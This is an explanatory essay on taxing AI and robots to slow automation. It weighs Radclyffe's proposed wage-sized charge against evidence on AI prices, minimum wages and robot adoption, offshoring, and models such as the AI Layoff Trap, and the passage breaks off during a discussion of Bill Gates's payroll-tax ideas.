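One firm's sales can't show how many other companies would stop using AI. They leave out the customers who found £12.71 an hour too expensive, and a small business can grow quickly even if most potential customers turn it down. The BBC gave no figures for the firm's growth. It is also unclear how many of its customers pay for each hour the work would have taken a human. Those who do may be getting a discount, because the firm's AI estimates the hours. If it estimated 20 hours for a job that would take a person 75, the true price would be £3.39 an hour.

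Customers may also be paying for speed. A supplier with a tender due on Friday can't wait two weeks for a clerk and might choose AI even if it cost more. Radclyffe told Thomas that the technology made the process "much shorter, much less painful". Where customers value that, a charge based on wages will deter fewer of them than the employer's sum suggests.

His prices are weaker evidence about a wage-sized tax, because the tax would be added to them. If the firm charged £12.71 an hour and the state took another £12.71, an hour's work would cost £25.42, more than the £22.62 an employer spends on someone earning £20 an hour. Radclyffe would have to cut his price to keep such employers as customers.

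### When AI gets cheaper every year

The cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye calculated the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could do it for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

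*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a price fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, based on prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Like Roodman and Bye, it measures the cost of reaching a benchmark score. The price per token would be a poorer guide, because newer models use more tokens. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr noted that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price may be a customer subsidy that could end.

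Of the two main kinds of charge, a percentage tax shrinks as AI prices fall, while a wage-sized tax grows relative to the price. If the AI for the data entry task cost £100 today and its price fell 13-fold in a year, to £7.69, a 10% tax on AI spending would fall from £10 to 77 pence. A wage-sized tax would rise from £953 to £991 because of the next increase in the minimum wage, and would go from almost 10 times the price of the AI to about 129 times. To collect £991 through a percentage tax, a government would need a rate of nearly 13,000%.

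A charge in pounds continues to influence people, whereas a percentage tax soon becomes too small to do so. But if the charge were linked to the minimum wage, the Low Pay Commission would be making decisions about technology each time it considered low pay. Cominetti (2026), in *It's good to be flexible*, explains that the commission had followed government targets for the adult rate since 2015, but this year used a new freedom to consider the state of the labour market.

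#### How long the delay would last

For work that AI can already do but only at a high price, a tax mostly buys time. The employer waits until the AI has become cheap enough to cover the tax as well. If the price falls steadily and switching costs nothing, the delay in years is

*ln(W ÷ (W − T)) ÷ ln(F)*

where *W* is the hourly cost of the worker, *T* is the tax, *F* is the number of times cheaper AI becomes each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. With no tax, the employer switches when the price of AI falls to *W*. With the tax, the price has to fall further, to *W − T*. The formula gives the time it takes to get from one to the other.

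In the table, the shorter delay in each range assumes that prices fall 13-fold a year, and the longer one that they fall 4.7-fold:

| Worker's hourly pay | Delay from a £3.28 tax | Delay from a £12.71 tax |
|---|---|---|
| £12.71 | 1 to 2 months | 10 to 17 months |
| £20 | About 1 month | 4 to 6 months |
| £30 | Less than 1 month | 2 to 4 months |

A 10% tax on AI spending would delay an employer's switch to AI by two to three weeks, whatever the worker earned. A minimum price of £12.71 would not delay it, because the employer would switch as soon as the cost of AI fell below £14.23, which is still above the minimum.

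These delays are short compared with the time governments take to pass a tax, let alone retrain a workforce. They are also rough estimates, because the price of using AI on science tests may fall faster than the price of finished office work, which also covers repeated attempts, ordinary software and the seller's profit.

The formula also leaves out switching costs, such as setting up the AI and checking its work, which could make the delay much longer. Checking takes human time, which does not get 13 times cheaper every year. If set-up and checking cost more than £1.52 an hour, a wage-sized tax would protect a minimum-wage clerk for as long as it stayed in force, however cheap AI became. A charge would therefore probably have its most lasting effect on work where AI is cheap but unreliable. Better models would gradually weaken that protection too, because their work would need less checking.

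The rate of adoption in Britain suggests that firms already find it difficult or expensive to switch to AI. AI costs far less than people for many tasks, yet only about a third of businesses with ten or more employees use it, and few use it extensively. Most managers either have not noticed the saving or expect trouble in getting it. A tax would have little effect on firms that would never try AI or that save a lot of money with it. It would mainly affect firms that are close to undecided, and it is hard to judge how many there are from surveys of who uses AI now.

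### What higher minimum wages did to robots

The closest evidence comes from policies that changed the cost of workers. A higher minimum wage makes machines cheaper relative to workers, which is the opposite of what a robot tax would do. If employers automate more when the minimum wage rises, they will probably automate less under a robot tax.

The best evidence on factories is *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised the adoption of industrial robots by roughly 8%, so if 100 plants would have adopted robots anyway, about 108 did. The economists who wrote it include Erik Brynjolfsson, who also led the study of American payroll data, and Robert Seamans, who opposed robot taxes in 2017.

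The researchers followed roughly 240,000 US manufacturing firms from 1992 to 2021, according to Fortune (2026). Customs records showed when each firm first imported robots from countries such as Japan and Germany, but they would miss a plant that bought its robots through an American dealer. States set different minimum wages, so the researchers could compare similar firms on either side of a state border. This is a good way to rule out national events, such as recessions, that affect both sides.

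Some workers also seem to have lost their jobs because of higher minimum wages. Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, used US survey data from 1980 to 2015 to study low-skilled workers in jobs that employers could easily automate. When the minimum wage went up, the share of such jobs held by low-skilled workers fell significantly.

The response may be weaker elsewhere. After Turkey suddenly raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016, manufacturers as a whole did not become significantly more likely to import robots. Medium-sized and large firms did, perhaps because they could spread the cost of a robot over more work.

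Taken at face value, the American result implies that a 10% tax on robots would reduce adoption by about 7% or 8%. The true figure could be higher, because most factory workers earn more than the minimum wage. Raising the minimum wage by 10% therefore adds much less than 10% to a plant's wage bill, yet plants still responded noticeably.

#### From robots to software

The same figure does not apply to AI agents. Industrial robots are expensive, and for many plants the choice between a robot and a worker is close, so a small change in cost can change the decision. When AI does for £1.33 what a clerk does for £14.23, a 10% tax adds 13 pence, which would change hardly any decisions near that price. But a wage-sized tax would multiply the cost of the AI more than tenfold, an increase too far outside the range of the robot studies to predict the response from them.

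A manufacturer also pays for a robot up front and uses it for years, so its managers have to guess what wages and taxes will be over that time. Most AI subscriptions can be cancelled within months. Firms should therefore respond faster to a charge on AI software than to one on robots, and resume using AI faster if a later government abolished the charge.

The robot studies support a modest version of Radclyffe's argument. Employers consider the relative cost of people and machines, so a large enough charge would slow adoption somewhat. The studies also show that government wage policy conflicts with his proposal. The National Living Wage rose by 11% between April 2024 and April 2026, which gave British employers more reason to automate low-paid work while Radclyffe was asking ministers to reduce that incentive.

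### South Korea's smaller tax break

In 2017, South Korea reduced the tax deductions that companies could claim for investing in automation, according to *An AI tax in the UK*, an article from the British advisory firm CHC. Supporters of robot taxes often mention South Korea as a country that already has one, but the 2017 change imposed no levy on robots.

The change was small. Companies had been able to deduct between 3% and 7% of the investment from their tax bills, depending on their size, and the government cut the deduction by at most two percentage points, or £2,000 on a machine costing £100,000. If Korean firms were about as sensitive to cost as the American plants, the change would have reduced the number adopting robots by around 2%.

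Any fall in robot adoption caused by South Korea's smaller tax break would be very hard to detect, partly because the country raised its minimum wage by 16.4% in January 2018. Based on the American figures, a wage increase of that size would raise robot adoption by about 13%, several times as much as the smaller tax break would reduce it. Anyone who looked only at how many robots Korean firms bought in the following years could easily conclude that the "robot tax" had no effect, or even that it increased robot adoption.

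The policy would also miss Radclyffe's main target, AI. Britain could copy it by giving companies less tax relief when they buy a welding robot. But an AI subscription is an ordinary running cost, like electricity, so cutting relief for investment would not affect it. If anything, companies would have a slightly stronger reason to automate office work before factory work.

### Buying the work from abroad

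Instead of choosing between a British worker and taxed AI, an employer can often get the work done in another country. Nicole Kobie warned in TechFinitive that a charge could send work overseas, since AI does not have to be based in Britain. She thought a ban on robots in the car industry would likewise only have made production leave faster.

How easily a firm can escape the charge depends on what it buys abroad. If a Cardiff company subscribes to an American AI service, the user is still in Britain, so the state can tax the purchase. Britain already does this in two ways.

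VAT on foreign purchases relies mostly on the buyer to report it, and most businesses have nothing to gain by hiding a purchase because they reclaim the tax on the same return. *Britain needs a new tax settlement for the age of AI*, an essay from the Labour-aligned organisation Progress, compares 20% VAT on an AI agent with the 31.4% of an average worker's labour costs that goes in tax. A business that reclaims its VAT pays no net VAT on the agent, so the comparison makes AI look more heavily taxed than it usually is.

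An AI charge would deter businesses only if they could not reclaim it, but they would then have a reason to hide their foreign purchases. HMRC already has some experience of this with banks and insurers, though there are far fewer banks than businesses that use AI.

The Digital Services Tax relies on the seller instead. The UK introduced it in April 2020 at a rate of 2% on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies wherever the company is based, but only to groups with more than £500 million a year of revenue from such services worldwide, so HMRC deals with a short list of well-known companies. A similar tax could reach the biggest AI developers, though it would miss smaller sellers, almost certainly including EA Global AI. It would also annoy the United States, which has repeatedly threatened tariffs over digital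 services taxes.

Neither method works well if the British firm buys the finished work instead of the AI. A Cardiff manufacturer could email its questionnaires to a contractor in Dublin, whose software fills them in. The invoice would be for administrative services and need not mention AI. HMRC could try to tax the AI used to produce imported services, much as the European Union charges importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, but a completed questionnaire looks the same whether a person or a machine filled it in.

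The larger the charge, the more a firm saves by buying the finished work from a country without the tax, so a charge big enough to slow AI is also one that firms have more reason to avoid. For the data entry task, buying from such a country would save £953 if Britain had a wage-sized tax, £246 if it had a replacement tax and £10 if it had a 10% tax on AI spending. Many firms would not bother to change supplier for £10, but they would for £953, and then the clerk would still lose the work and the Treasury would collect nothing.

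A wage-sized tax might even lead British companies to send some work overseas instead of giving it to AI. The cheapest taxed AI would cost them a little over £12.71 an hour, which is more than a clerk costs in countries with much lower wages.

Some work can't easily be moved abroad. A hospital needs its receptionists near its patients, and a council will be reluctant to send residents' benefit claims overseas. Firms also worry about confidentiality, and moving a whole office is slow and expensive. The risk of losing work to other countries is greatest for tasks that are already easy to send abroad, such as bookkeeping, customer support and form-filling. Most of what Radclyffe's company does is work of this kind.

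### Who would end up poorer

AI firms could not bear all of a wage-sized tax, even if they were legally liable for it. If the software for the data entry task sells for £100 and the tax is £953, someone else would have to pay £853 even if the seller gave the software away. With a replacement tax of £246, others would pay at least £146. Only a charge well below the price of the AI, such as 10% of it, could come mainly out of the seller's profits.

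Even then, the large technology companies would probably pass the tax on to their customers. When the Digital Services Tax came in, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%, and Google added 2% to the bill for advertisements shown in the UK. Both companies could do this because British businesses had few good alternatives. An AI company with many close competitors might have to absorb more of the tax, unless those competitors faced it too.

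British businesses would therefore hand over most of the money, as Kobie expected, but some could recover it from their customers. If every accountant in the country paid the same charge, they could all raise their fees, and their clients would bear much of it. Exporters would find it harder to raise prices. Thomas reported that British Rototherm sells its instruments in about 90 countries, and its foreign competitors would not pay a British tax on AI. If Rototherm charged more, it would risk losing orders, so the tax would come out of profits, wages or future investment. Councils and hospitals would pay it from public budgets, so the Treasury would be collecting money that taxpayers had already provided.

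Employers would also bear a cost if the charge worked as intended and they kept the worker. In the data entry example, a firm that employed a clerk because of the tax would spend £1,067 on work it could have bought for £100. The firm would owe no tax, so the £967 difference would not appear in government accounts. Over a full year, the difference would come to about £25,000 per job.

Some of that money reaches the clerk, who keeps a wage. Workers who use AI to do more could lose, because the charge makes each of them more expensive to equip, and their employer may hire fewer or pay them less. The experts who approve EA Global AI's drafts would get less help with the tedious part of their work, while the clerks who used to write those drafts would be more likely to keep their jobs. A charge on every human-equivalent hour would fall at the same rate on AI that helps workers and AI that replaces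 them.

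## Whether slower adoption would leave people better off

A charge that keeps a minimum-wage clerk in work that software could do costs the employer about £25,000 a year, so the delay needs to be worth at least that much to somebody. Supporters of slower automation give several reasons why it could be:

- Displaced workers need time to retrain, or to reach retirement.
- Governments need time to prepare.
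- Firms may automate faster than is good even for themselves, because each ignores the costs it puts on the others.

All of these assume that AI will displace many people and that a charge would slow it down, but neither is certain.

### Why economists usually leave machines untaxed

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved the production efficiency theorem, which holds that a government should not normally tax the inputs firms buy, such as machines and software. Such a tax leads firms to produce the same goods in a more expensive way, which leaves less for everyone to share. The government does better to let firms produce as cheaply as they can and then use other taxes and benefits to help people who lose out, even if those measures do some damage of their own.

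In Radclyffe's data entry example, an employer can pay £1,067 for a clerk or £100 for software to produce the same spreadsheet. If the clerk spends the 75 hours the software saves on other work worth £1,067, the country gains that work for £100 of software. If the clerk finds nothing else to do, the country gains no output. The clerk and the Treasury then lose £1,067, of which the employer keeps £967 and the other £100 may go abroad. But the clerk's other work would only need to be worth £1.33 an hour to cover the cost of the software.

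The theorem depends on the government being able to compensate the losers in other ways. According to *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017), the government would need enough separate taxes to change every relative price in the economy, including different tax rates for people who earn the same amount in different occupations. Britain's income tax does not vary by occupation, so a clerk who earns £25,000 in a year owes the same as a consultant who earns it in ten weeks. The theorem also ignores the costs that firms impose on one another, and it assumes that displaced workers can borrow to get through a bad year and will find other work. Economists who favour taxing robots usually drop one of these assumptions.

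### Small taxes to narrow the wage gap

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro drop the assumption about compensation. Their model has routine workers, such as clerks, and non-routine workers, such as professionals. "Robots" are anything that replaces routine workers and helps non-routine ones, which can include software.

The government in the model wants to support clerks but can see only what people earn. If it is generous to everyone on a clerk's income, some professionals will work only a day or two a week, earn as much as a clerk, and collect the support too. A robot tax raises clerks' pay relative to professionals' pay, which makes this less tempting and lets the government be more generous. The tax works only because clerks and professionals cannot easily do each other's jobs. If they could, their relative pay would be fixed and the tax would achieve nothing.

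The best robot tax in this model is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and then zero. It lasts until the people who chose a routine occupation before they knew about the robots, and can no longer change, have retired. Younger people can still choose, and protecting routine work for them would encourage them to go into it. The model doesn't support Bill Gates's argument about lost revenue, because in it automation raises total tax receipts.

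In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) started from the measured effect of robots on wages rather than from detailed assumptions about how robots work. They used a study that found that one more robot per 1,000 American workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. They concluded that the best tax was between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, as Dizikes (2022) reported in *Should we tax robots?*. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

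The benefit of such taxes may also be tiny. Thuemmel (2023), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, finds that a government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them as they become cheaper. But the government can get most of the improvement by adjusting income tax, and the extra gain from treating robots differently from other equipment is close to zero. An earlier version (Thuemmel, 2018) found instead that the tax itself became negligible as robots got cheaper, but it also found that the gains were small.

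All three models were built for machines that replace lower-paid workers, but AI may replace higher-paid ones. Klein Teeselink's British study found the fall in employment mainly in high-wage occupations. If that continues, a tax on AI would mostly protect the pay of analysts and lawyers, and the argument from inequality would weaken or even reverse. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds a different reason for a tax, which applies once people in cognitive jobs start to consider moving to manual ones, and suggests this could happen soon.

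### Time to retrain

A displaced clerk who expects to earn a decent wage again in three years will probably be unable to borrow against that wage to pay this month's rent. A large employer can usually wait for the savings from automation or borrow against them. It may therefore automate a job for gains several years away, at a time when losing the income harms the clerk most.

Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, built a model in which displaced workers move to new jobs slowly and cannot borrow freely. In the model, firms automate considerably faster than is best, and slowing them down raises welfare by 4%. The government would want to slow automation even if it did not care about inequality, and the gains remain important even with generous social insurance. Of the models that favour delay, this is probably the strongest challenge to Diamond and Mirrlees's conclusion, because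 better benefits do not remove the problem. Its main result is a speed of automation, which does not translate directly into pounds per hour.

#### The retraining queue

Retraining can also become congested. Colleges have a limited number of teachers and places, so they can't retrain workers twice as fast just because workers are displaced twice as fast. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models this congestion using American data. In both of its main scenarios, AI eventually takes over 35% of work. The scenarios differ only in how long AI takes to get from 10% to 90% of that total, which is 14.6 years in one and 4.4 in the other.

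In the slower transition, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26% in the faster one. When the transition is faster, workers wait longer to return to work, and those who retrain enter their new occupations together, which pushes down wages there. Some then choose disability benefits or early retirement instead.

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner, so Levy Yeyati calculated how large those benefits would have to be to make up for the harm. He found that labour productivity would have to rise by 7.2%, or by 12% if free time after leaving work is given no value. He compared this with forecasts of about 4% and 9%, based on work by the OECD, so the benefits might or might not outweigh the harm.

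The case for faster adoption is much stronger for software that costs pennies. The model's 7.2% rise in productivity equals a saving of roughly 38% of the displaced workers' pay when spread over all the work that AI takes over. The data entry software cuts the cost of the work by 91%. If most AI saved that much, the faster transition would easily leave people better off than the slower one, even if a quarter of displaced workers never returned to work.

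Radclyffe's charge is also unlikely to produce the slower transition that Levy Yeyati describes, in which workers benefit because displacement is spread over an extra decade. If AI prices keep falling quickly, a wage-sized tax would postpone the replacement of a minimum-wage clerk by perhaps 10 to 17 months. If every clerk's replacement were delayed by a similar period, the same number of people would lose their jobs just as quickly, about a year later. To spread out the job losses, ministers would have to raise the charge when displacement was at its highest and lower it afterwards. Radclyffe's description of the charge as a "lever" is compatible with adjusting it in this way.

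The model gives a rough idea of how large such a charge should be. One extra worker displaced at the peak of the slower transition costs other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. For a worker displaced five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. An annual charge of about 25% of average pay during those five years would make an employer take the difference into account. Covering the displaced worker's own losses as well would raise the charge to about 38%. At a typical wage of £20 an hour, these charges come to £4.90 and £7.60 for each hour of work replaced. The figures apply when AI is displacing about 2.6% of the workforce every year, which in Britain would be nearly 900,000 people, and no study has so far found displacement close to that rate.

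#### Time for the government

Slower adoption gives governments time to learn as well as to act. Forecasts of how AI will affect jobs "diverge sharply", according to a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, yet many people see the next few years as critical for planning. After a year's delay, ministers could see which forecasts were wrong before committing money to a policy.

The value of a year's delay depends on how it is used. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling the capacity to retrain people cuts the cost that an extra displaced worker puts on others from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31. A government that used the delay to hire teachers and open training places would get far more from it than one that only waited. It could also do much of this without a charge on AI.

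### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, makes the argument that has attracted the most attention in 2026, which is that firms harm themselves by automating. Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces a worker, the worker's lost spending reduces the sales of every firm in the market. The firm keeps the whole saving but bears only a small part of the lost sales. The rest is an externality, a cost that the firm's decision imposes on others.

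Suppose ten firms each employ one worker at £100 a day, and AI could do the same work for £40. A displaced worker finds no other income and used to spend £80 of the £100 at these ten firms, whose sales are spread evenly among them. A firm that automates saves £60, and its decision reduces each firm's daily sales by £8. The change in daily profit is then:

| Firms that automate | Each firm that automates | Each firm that keeps its worker |
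|---|---|---|
| None | – | £0 |
| One | +£52 | −£8 |
| Nine | −£12 | −£72 |
| All ten | −£20 | – |

A firm is £52 better off if it automates, whatever the other nine do. So all ten automate, the workers lose their jobs, and the owners of each firm end up £20 a day worse off than if none had automated.

The firms cannot easily avoid this by making an agreement. If all ten promised to keep their workers, any of them could still gain £52 by breaking the promise, and the others might not notice how it had reorganised its office. If only nine made the pact, the tenth would be free to take the gain. Falk and Tsoukalas also argue that bargaining between a firm and its own staff does not address the main problem, since most of the damage is to the sales of other firms.

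#### Why they favour a tax

Falk and Tsoukalas asked whether each of several remedies would change a firm's decision to automate one more task. A tax on profits would not, because a firm that keeps three quarters of its profit still prefers the more profitable choice. A basic income would not either, because it raises sales whether or not the firm automates. Retraining and giving workers shares in the firm would help, but only partly.

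That leaves a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that it causes other firms:

*tax = share of pay spent in the sector × share of pay not recovered × wage × (1 − 1 ÷ number of firms)*

In the example, the tax is 80% × 100% × £100 × 0.9, or £72. A firm that automated would save £60, lose £8 in sales and pay £72 in tax, so it would keep its worker. In one of Falk and Tsoukalas's own illustrations, seven firms compete, and workers spend half their pay in the sector and recover 30% of what they lose. With these values, the tax is 30% of the wage, and it would be 35% with a very large number of firms.

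Their full model also includes the cost of fitting AI into a business, which rises as the firm automates harder tasks. With the same illustrative values, competing firms automate 65% of tasks, although their combined profit would be highest at 35%. Some automation continues under the tax, so the tax raises revenue, which they suggest using for retraining. As more displaced people found good jobs, less consumer spending would be lost and the tax could fall.

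#### What the critics dispute

The conclusion depends heavily on how much income displaced workers recover. Optimists point out that past technologies created work as well as destroying it. Fortune (2026) reported one such argument in May, that America lost about a million bookkeepers after the spreadsheet arrived and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, automation would increase spending, and the government should subsidise it under Falk and Tsoukalas's own formula. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses. The bookkeeping figures do not show whether displaced workers recovered their income, because many of the analysts were presumably different people. But Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement has not yet reached the scale their trap requires, and they describe the trap as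 a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

Another objection is that the firm's owners spend or invest what it saves, so the money isn't lost. MacDonell, an economist quoted by Finviz, made this point against a different prediction, that AI would cause demand to collapse, and added that the US central bank could cut interest rates if spending fell. Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that owners would have to spend enough of the saving in the same sector to replace what the workers had spent. In the example, the owners would have to spend £80 out of a £60 saving, which is impossible. But the model covers only one sector, here the same ten firms, so it leaves out what others earn if the owners buy a car or build a warehouse.

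Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, takes a position between the two sides. In that model, increases in demand offset most of the loss from workers exposed to automation. The offset is incomplete partly because relatively few people own the shares that benefit from AI.

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, accept that layoffs reduce other firms' sales but dispute that automating is always a firm's best choice. In their model, a law practice or design studio that keeps its team of specialists earns a wider margin on each sale because clients will pay more for the work. The specialists' salaries are a fixed cost, so keeping the team is worthwhile only when business is good. This allows two stable outcomes. Either every firm keeps its team and local spending stays high enough to pay for the teams, or every firm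 automates and spending falls until no firm acting alone can afford to rebuild its team.

The difference affects how long a policy would have to last. In Falk and Tsoukalas's trap, firms would start automating again as soon as the government removed the tax. In Banerjee and Wang's account, a temporary scheme would be enough, because teams would cover their own costs once they were back. Automated firms would pay those that keep their teams, and the scheme would use no public money.

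The model describes a region that shares its currency and interest rate with the rest of the country and buys its AI from outside, which fits Wales quite well. The Bank of England will not cut interest rates because of a slump in Cardiff alone. But the model applies to firms whose clients pay extra for human work, and few clients will pay extra to have a person fill in a supplier questionnaire.

Scott Santens, a campaigner for basic income, disputes Falk and Tsoukalas's dismissal of that policy, although Santens calls their core idea "genuinely good".

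#### The trap and very cheap software

The simple version of the trap disappears if AI is cheap enough. If AI in the example cost £10 a day instead of £40 and all ten firms automated, each would save £90, lose £80 in sales and end up £10 better off. The workers would still be out of a job, which is a good reason to help them, but the firms would no longer be harming themselves.

Radclyffe's data entry software is well past that point. It does an hour of work for £1.33, while a clerk costs the employer £14.23, a saving of £12.90. The clerk's pay for that hour is £12.71. Even if the clerk lost all of it and would have spent every penny at the firms that automated, those firms would together save more than they lost in sales. The loss would be larger if the clerk's lower spending also reduced other people's incomes, and so their spending. Exporters such as British Rototherm stand to lose even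 less, since few of their customers are displaced British clerks.

A tax could still be justified in the fuller version of the model, which includes the cost of fitting AI into the business. The excess automation in that version consists of the hardest tasks, which are barely worth automating for firms. Acemoglu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about automation that displaces workers without raising productivity much. Neither argument applies to software as cheap as the kind Radclyffe wants to tax.

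### The rates compared

The table applies these models' rates to the data entry task, assuming the software costs £100. The figures based on the retraining queue again use typical pay of £20 an hour.

| Source | Tax | Charge on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Costinot and Werning | 1% to 3.7% of the machine's value | £1 to £3.70 |
| Rebelo and colleagues | 5.1%, falling to zero over three decades | £5.10 at first |
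| Acemoglu and colleagues | 10.15% | £10.15 |
| *The AI Layoff Trap*, illustrative values | 30% to 35% of the wage | £286 to £334 |
| Calculated from Levy Yeyati's retraining queue | 25% to 38% of average pay, at the peak | £368 to £572 |
| Wage-sized tax | £12.71 an hour | £953 |

The percentage taxes look tiny partly because the software is cheap. Even on a machine that cost as much as the clerk, a 5.1% tax would be only 73 pence an hour and a 10.15% tax would be £1.44. A wage-sized tax on the data entry software is equivalent to a rate of 953%.

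Only *The AI Layoff Trap* can produce a charge as large as the wage, and only under extreme assumptions. Displaced workers would have to have spent all their pay in the sector, and then recover none of their lost income through benefits or new jobs. There would also have to be so many competing firms that each bore almost none of the loss it caused. But British workers also pay tax, rent and foreign companies, and most people who lose a job eventually find another.

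On plausible assumptions, none of the models supports a charge of £12.71 an hour on software that costs pennies. The £246 replacement tax is closer to what the trap and queue models imply, although Radclyffe proposed it for a different reason. Even that tax would make sense only if AI were displacing far more workers than it is now, and it would work best on AI that barely saves money.

### What delay costs

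If the productivity forecasts that Levy Yeyati used are right, and AI eventually raises output by 4% to 9%, delaying the whole process by a year would cost 4% to 9% of one year's output, or very roughly £120 billion to £280 billion for Britain. A charge would cost less than a complete pause, because it stops only the uses of AI that save less than the charge. A small charge therefore does little harm, but the damage grows quickly with the rate. Doubling the charge stops about twice as many uses, and the average use it stops is worth about twice as much, so the loss is roughly four times as large. By the same reasoning, a wage-sized tax would do about 15 times as much damage as the £3.28 replacement tax.

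People who never worked in a job exposed to automation would bear part of this cost, through more expensive services and tighter council budgets. ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) argued that countries with slow productivity growth and a large generation about to retire should not discourage investment in machinery. The argument applies to Britain too. If there are fewer workers for each pensioner, each worker has to produce more or some people have to live on less.

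A country that slows adoption alone also risks losing orders to countries that do not. If a British exporter lost enough business, the clerks protected by the tax would lose their jobs anyway. Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, and suggest international coordination or a border charge like those some governments use for carbon.

A firm that adopts AI a year late pays much less, because prices are falling fast, and it can copy what worked elsewhere. A business that sells only to local customers may lose very little by delaying. Waiting is riskiest where early adopters win customers who then stay with them.

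### Shiller and Summers

Two economists set out the main positions in March 2017, after Gates had proposed his tax. Larry Summers wrote in the Financial Times that he saw no logic in singling out robots, because airport check-in kiosks and word processors also save labour, and vaccines reduce the work available for doctors. He added that much new technology gives people better products as well as cheaper ones. His main objection was close to Diamond and Mirrlees's. He argued that if 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100, a high enough tax would stop the robots from being built, and that society would do better to take the extra output and use some of it to protect the people displaced.

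Robert Shiller, a Nobel prize-winning economist at Yale, defended a robot tax later that month in *Robotization Without Taxation?*, a column for Project Syndicate. He favored a moderate tax, perhaps only a temporary one, to slow disruptive technology a little while people adjusted. The money could pay for wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. He expected voters to see this as fair, so he thought it would last longer than more obvious redistribution.

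Summers's argument is stronger than Shiller's if governments compensate the people who lose out. Shiller's depends on the suspicion that they won't, or that voters will soon tire of paying. That suspicion is reasonable, but a government that can't pass a benefit for displaced clerks may not be able to pass a tax on their employers either. Shiller was also defending a much milder measure than a tax as large as a worker's wage.

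The economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2017), that even if society gains when people have jobs, a government could subsidise their wages instead of taxing machines. He added that a firm that gives up robots because of a tax might use more natural resources instead of hiring people nearby.

### Knowing when to stop

Most of these economists want a tax that shrinks or ends, but they would end it for different reasons:

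- Rebelo and colleagues would stop when the workers who can no longer change occupation have retired.
- Falk and Tsoukalas would lower the rate as displaced workers recovered more of their income.
- Banerjee and Wang would stop the payments between firms once all the teams were back.
- Costinot and Werning expect the right rate to fall as each additional robot has less effect on wages.

The British government could measure some of this with better indicators than the unemployment rate. HMRC's payroll records show what people earn before and after they leave a job, so officials could track how long displaced clerks take to get back to their old pay. Colleges could report how long people wait for a training place.

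While the charge is in force, though, its results are hard to interpret. If few clerks are losing their jobs, the charge may be protecting them, or AI may never have threatened them. Ministers could test this by lowering the rate gradually, or by lowering it first in a few occupations and comparing them with the rest, but some people might lose their jobs as a result.

Politics would also make the tax harder to abolish. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro found that even a well-meaning government would be tempted to break its promise to end it, because there would still be routine workers whom the tax could help, including younger ones who had chosen their occupation in the meantime. If young people expected this, fewer would learn other skills, and there would be more workers to protect the next time. The protected workers and their employers would also have adapted to the tax and would lobby to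 keep it.

The usual safeguard is an expiry date in the law, so that Parliament has to vote to continue the tax. British experience is not very encouraging. Robert Peel brought back income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and it still expires every year on 5 April unless Parliament renews it, which Parliament has always done.

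## Other taxes and policies with the same aims

Radclyffe has given three reasons for his charge at different times: to slow the adoption of AI, to replace lost tax revenue, and to put human and machine work on an equal footing. Economists, politicians and the heads of AI companies have proposed other policies with one or more of these aims. Few would slow the adoption of AI much, but most would be easier to run than a minimum wage for robots because nobody would have to estimate how long a person would have taken to do the same work.

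### Bill Gates's payroll tax for machines

Gates comes closest to sharing all three aims. In *Bill Gates* (Delaney, 2017), he said that governments should be willing to tax robots and "even slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat". Officials could use the time to find out which communities automation was hurting most and which retraining programmes worked. The tax would help to pay people, including factory workers who had lost their jobs to robots, to look after the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs.

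Gates returned to the subject in August 2026 with an essay calling for taxes on robots and AI tokens. American employers pay payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually deduct a robot's full cost immediately, so the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", according to Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*. Gates is right about the payroll tax, but the deduction for robots matters less than he implies because employers also deduct wages in full.

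Gates now says the economists who criticised him in 2017 overlook the value of work to people and to society. He argues that a country growing rich from AI can afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". Pringle reports that he also wants to spare uses that make medicine and education cheaper. Officials would therefore have to decide which uses to tax.

A few weeks later he proposed charging payroll tax on each "unit of labour", human or machine. According to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026), American workers pay 7.65% of their wages towards state pensions and health insurance for the elderly, and their employers pay the same amount, for a total of 15.3%.

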